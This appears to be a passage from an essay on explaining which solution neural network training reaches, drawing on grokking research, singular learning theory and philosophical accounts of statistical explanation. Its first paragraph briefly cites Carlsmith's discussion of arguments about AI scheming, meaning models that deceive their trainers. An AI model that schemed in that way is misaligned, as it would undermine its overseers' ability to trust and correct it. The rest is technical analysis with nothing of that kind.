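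In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith discusses what follows if SGD reliably reaches the kind of model it favours. Enough training would then lead there by some route, and arguments about the route would be irrelevant. This is an equilibrium explanation, and it depends heavily on training lasting long enough. If training stops earlier, explaining the resulting model still requires the sequence of causes that produced it.

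### One run or the odds over many

The random nudges in the table raise a problem that neither form of explanation settles by itself. We can calculate the distribution of answers, but it isn't obvious that the distribution explains any one answer. Woodward (2025) argues in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* that it doesn't. On his view, quantum mechanics explains why a radium atom has a certain probability of decaying within an hour, but not why a particular atom decayed.

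His reason is that an explanation should identify something the outcome depended on. If the probability of decay had been higher or lower, the atom still might or might not have decayed, so the probability made no definite difference. He extends this to groups of events. If a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, the chance of exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is about 0.03. The bias explains why this result has that probability, but not why it happened.

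Woodward notes that the great majority of philosophers who have written on the subject disagree with him. Michael Strevens, for example, holds that a probability does explain an outcome, and explains it better when it is high. This fits the thought that an ice cube melts in warm water because melting is overwhelmingly likely. Woodward replies that learning that nearly all ice cubes melt in warm water would not help someone puzzled by one that did, but an account of what the high probability depends on would.

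The disagreement is over whether explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected or showing what it depended on. Woodward has the better case on the choice between A and B. The volumes around A and B would have been the same if this run had ended at B, so they can't be what made the difference. Volume or drift may therefore explain the probability of reaching A, but not why this run reached it. Few people will care about that missing explanation when the odds are $10^8$ to 1, but it is most of what people want to know when 8 runs in 12 succeed.

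An uncertain outcome can still have a cause. Woodward discusses Jones, who has paresis, a disease that only untreated syphilis causes. Perhaps a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop it. Jones's syphilis still explains his paresis, because he would not have developed paresis without it. But if Smith also has untreated syphilis and doesn't develop paresis, his syphilis doesn't explain why, even though that was the more likely outcome.

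Ali's transformers are a similar case. Starting from small initial weights, 8 of 12 runs with weight decay learned to combine symbols, while runs without it stayed near chance. Weight decay therefore explains why each of the eight runs succeeded, but not why the other four failed.

### A network that generalizes late

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that a network can fit its training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improve on them. They called this grokking. It is common in networks that learn modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Grokking is relevant to the choice between equally good solutions because the network moves from one that memorizes the training sums to one that works on all sums, while its training accuracy stays at 100 percent.

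The two-weight model can show a simple version of this. Suppose the true rule is (1, 2), so the right answer for the new input (1, 0) is 1, and any answer within 0.1 counts as correct. A run with weight decay that starts at (2, 0) answers the training input correctly from step 6, but the new input only from about step 2,750. Between those steps, the training loss hardly changes while the decay slowly moves the weights along the line of solutions.

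Explaining this run requires both the end state and the sequence of causes. Weight decay leads to a point near (1, 2) from any start, but this run gets there late because it started at (2, 0). In a run that starts at (0, 0), the answer for the new input is correct by step 4, before the answer for the training input. Weight decay helps here only because the true rule has small weights. If the true rule were (3, 1), weight decay would make the predictions worse.

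Vikrant Varma and colleagues gave an explanation of this kind for real networks in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They proposed that a network learns a memorizing circuit quickly and a generalizing circuit more slowly, but that the generalizing circuit is more efficient because it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it. The loss distinguishes the two solutions only when the weight penalty is added.

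Varma and colleagues also argued that memorizing requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while generalizing doesn't. Suppose memorizing requires one unit of squared weight per example and generalizing requires 500 units in total. Memorizing then requires less with 400 examples, and generalizing requires less with 600. So a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a set below some critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this reversal and called it ungrokking. It is strong evidence for an equilibrium explanation, because the network did not keep the generalizing solution it had already learned.

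**From lazy training to feature learning.** Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, produced grokking in a two-layer network trained to reproduce a polynomial, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network first fitted the examples using its random starting features, which suited the task badly. Its features changed enough for it to generalize only later, when the training loss was already low. The delay depended on how well the starting features matched the task and on a factor that scales the network's output, which controls how fast its features change.

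The network first fits with poor features and then improves them. This explanation is more useful than most explanations by sequence because a researcher can set the scaling factor before training and predict whether there will be a delay.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains the change from memorizing to generalizing by the learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy. On this view, the generalizing solution has a lower coefficient than the memorizing one and so a larger share of the Bayesian posterior. The study trained networks with a squaring activation and 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The estimated coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new sums climbed. Although the estimates used only the training data, they tracked an improvement that training accuracy did not show.

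The study also derives formulas for the coefficient, but they don't establish which solution has the lower one. With 53 hours and 1,024 neurons, the memorizing solution has a coefficient of at most 27,136, while the formula for the later solution gives 80,896 if every neuron does something different. The later solution's coefficient would be lower only if it effectively used fewer than about 344 neurons, which the study allows for but does not show. The formulas also aren't strictly comparable, because the one for memorizing treats the hidden layer's weights as fixed. The evidence that the later solution has a lower coefficient is therefore the measured fall.

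That fall in the coefficient may be compatible with Fan and colleagues' modular arithmetic experiments, even though the low-loss volume in those experiments shrank as test accuracy rose. A lower coefficient doesn't guarantee a larger volume at any particular tolerance. In the 2026 study, the total curvature of the loss began to rise once the networks had generalized, although the coefficient kept falling. So a network can become more degenerate in some directions while becoming sharper in others, and its total low-loss volume at a practical tolerance could grow or shrink.

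The coefficient also doesn't determine when the change happens, which the 2026 study leaves to the dynamics of training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) treats grokking like a chemical reaction and tries to predict its timing from the difference in free energy before and after. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on 40 percent of the sums modulo 53. Among the 168 that grokked, the difference in free energy was only weakly related to the time they took, and a second test on another kind of network was inconclusive. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, and Lakkapragada lists estimating the corresponding barrier for grokking as future work.

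### Interventions that separate the three accounts

In most of these experiments, the possible causes change together. The main experiment of the 2026 study used weight decay, which could have lowered the coefficient and improved the predictions without the coefficient influencing training. The table lists the results to expect under each account when someone changes the training.

| Change | Circuit efficiency | Shift to feature learning | Degeneracy |
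|---|---|---|---|
| Remove weight decay and noise | No late improvement | Late improvement still possible | No late improvement |
| Rescale the output so that features change from the start | Delay may remain | Delay shrinks or disappears | No clear prediction |
| After the network generalizes, continue with weight decay on a much smaller training set | Return to memorizing | No return | Return only if the smaller set reverses the order of the coefficients |

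Kumar and colleagues' experiment fits the top row for feature learning, and ungrokking fits the bottom row for efficiency. These results don't show that only one of them is a true cause. Woodward changes his paresis example so that a second cause can also produce the disease. If a patient has both causes, having syphilis no longer shows that syphilis was responsible. Grokking seems to be similar. Kumar and colleagues' network shows that grokking doesn't always require weight decay, but weight decay may still have been responsible in a particular network trained on modular addition.

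A researcher can test whether weight decay caused a network to generalize by rerunning the training with the same seed and batches but without weight decay. If the network still generalizes at about the same step, weight decay wasn't the cause.

Degeneracy is harder to isolate because nobody can set the coefficient directly. One could hold the total size of the weights fixed throughout training, which removes the advantage of small weights, and see whether the coefficient still falls when the network generalizes. One could also apply the method Wang and Murfet used with parentheses to addition, choosing extra training sums that should raise one solution's coefficient without changing the other's.

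*Same features, different encodings* compares networks induced to grok a task with networks induced to learn the same task steadily. It covers three tasks: recognizing phases of a simple model of magnetism, modular addition and classifying handwritten digits. As the title suggests, the path may matter less for which features a network learns than for how it encodes them, so whether grokking is path-dependent depends on whether one is trying to explain the features or their encoding.

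### What an explanation has to include

The answer to "Why did this network generalize?" can depend on which alternative is being considered. Circuit efficiency can explain why a network ended up generalizing rather than memorizing, and a lazy start can explain why it generalized late rather than at once. Neither explains why it used one spacing around the circle rather than another. The only available explanation for that may be the particular starting weights.

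A selection rule must identify which of two solutions training will reach, so "training prefers simple solutions" is too vague to be one. A more precise rule is that training with weight decay ends at the solution that fits the data with the smallest sum of squared weights. For linear models, this holds from any starting point if the decay is weak and the run is long. For nonlinear networks, it may hold only approximately or only from some starting points.

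A rule can be useful without being the whole explanation. In *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, Potochnik (2008) distinguishes two uses of optimality models in biology. Biologists who use a model in the strong sense claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait, while those who use it in the weak sense claim only that it represents selection's part correctly, and the trait may fall short of the optimum. She argues that most biologists intend the weak use.

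Her example also shows why the range matters. Even if running on two legs were better for kangaroos than hopping, they would probably never evolve it, because the first changes toward it would make them worse at moving. A network may likewise have no path of decreasing loss from its starting point to the solution that a rule ranks highest. Someone who proposes an implicit objective should state whether it explains the whole selection or only one influence on it, and for which starting points.

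A larger volume around the generalizing solution could explain how likely training is to reach it. Explaining why one of Lakkapragada's 168 networks grokked and another did not would require identifying a difference between those two runs, such as their starting weights.

If a cause explains which solution training selects, changing that cause should change the outcome, or its probability, in the predicted direction. The effect should also be larger than it would be without the proposed preference. For the degeneracy account of grokking, a fair null model would be networks whose weights shrink by the same amount but which never generalize. If their coefficients fall just as far, the fall during grokking is not evidence that training selected the generalizing solution for its degeneracy.
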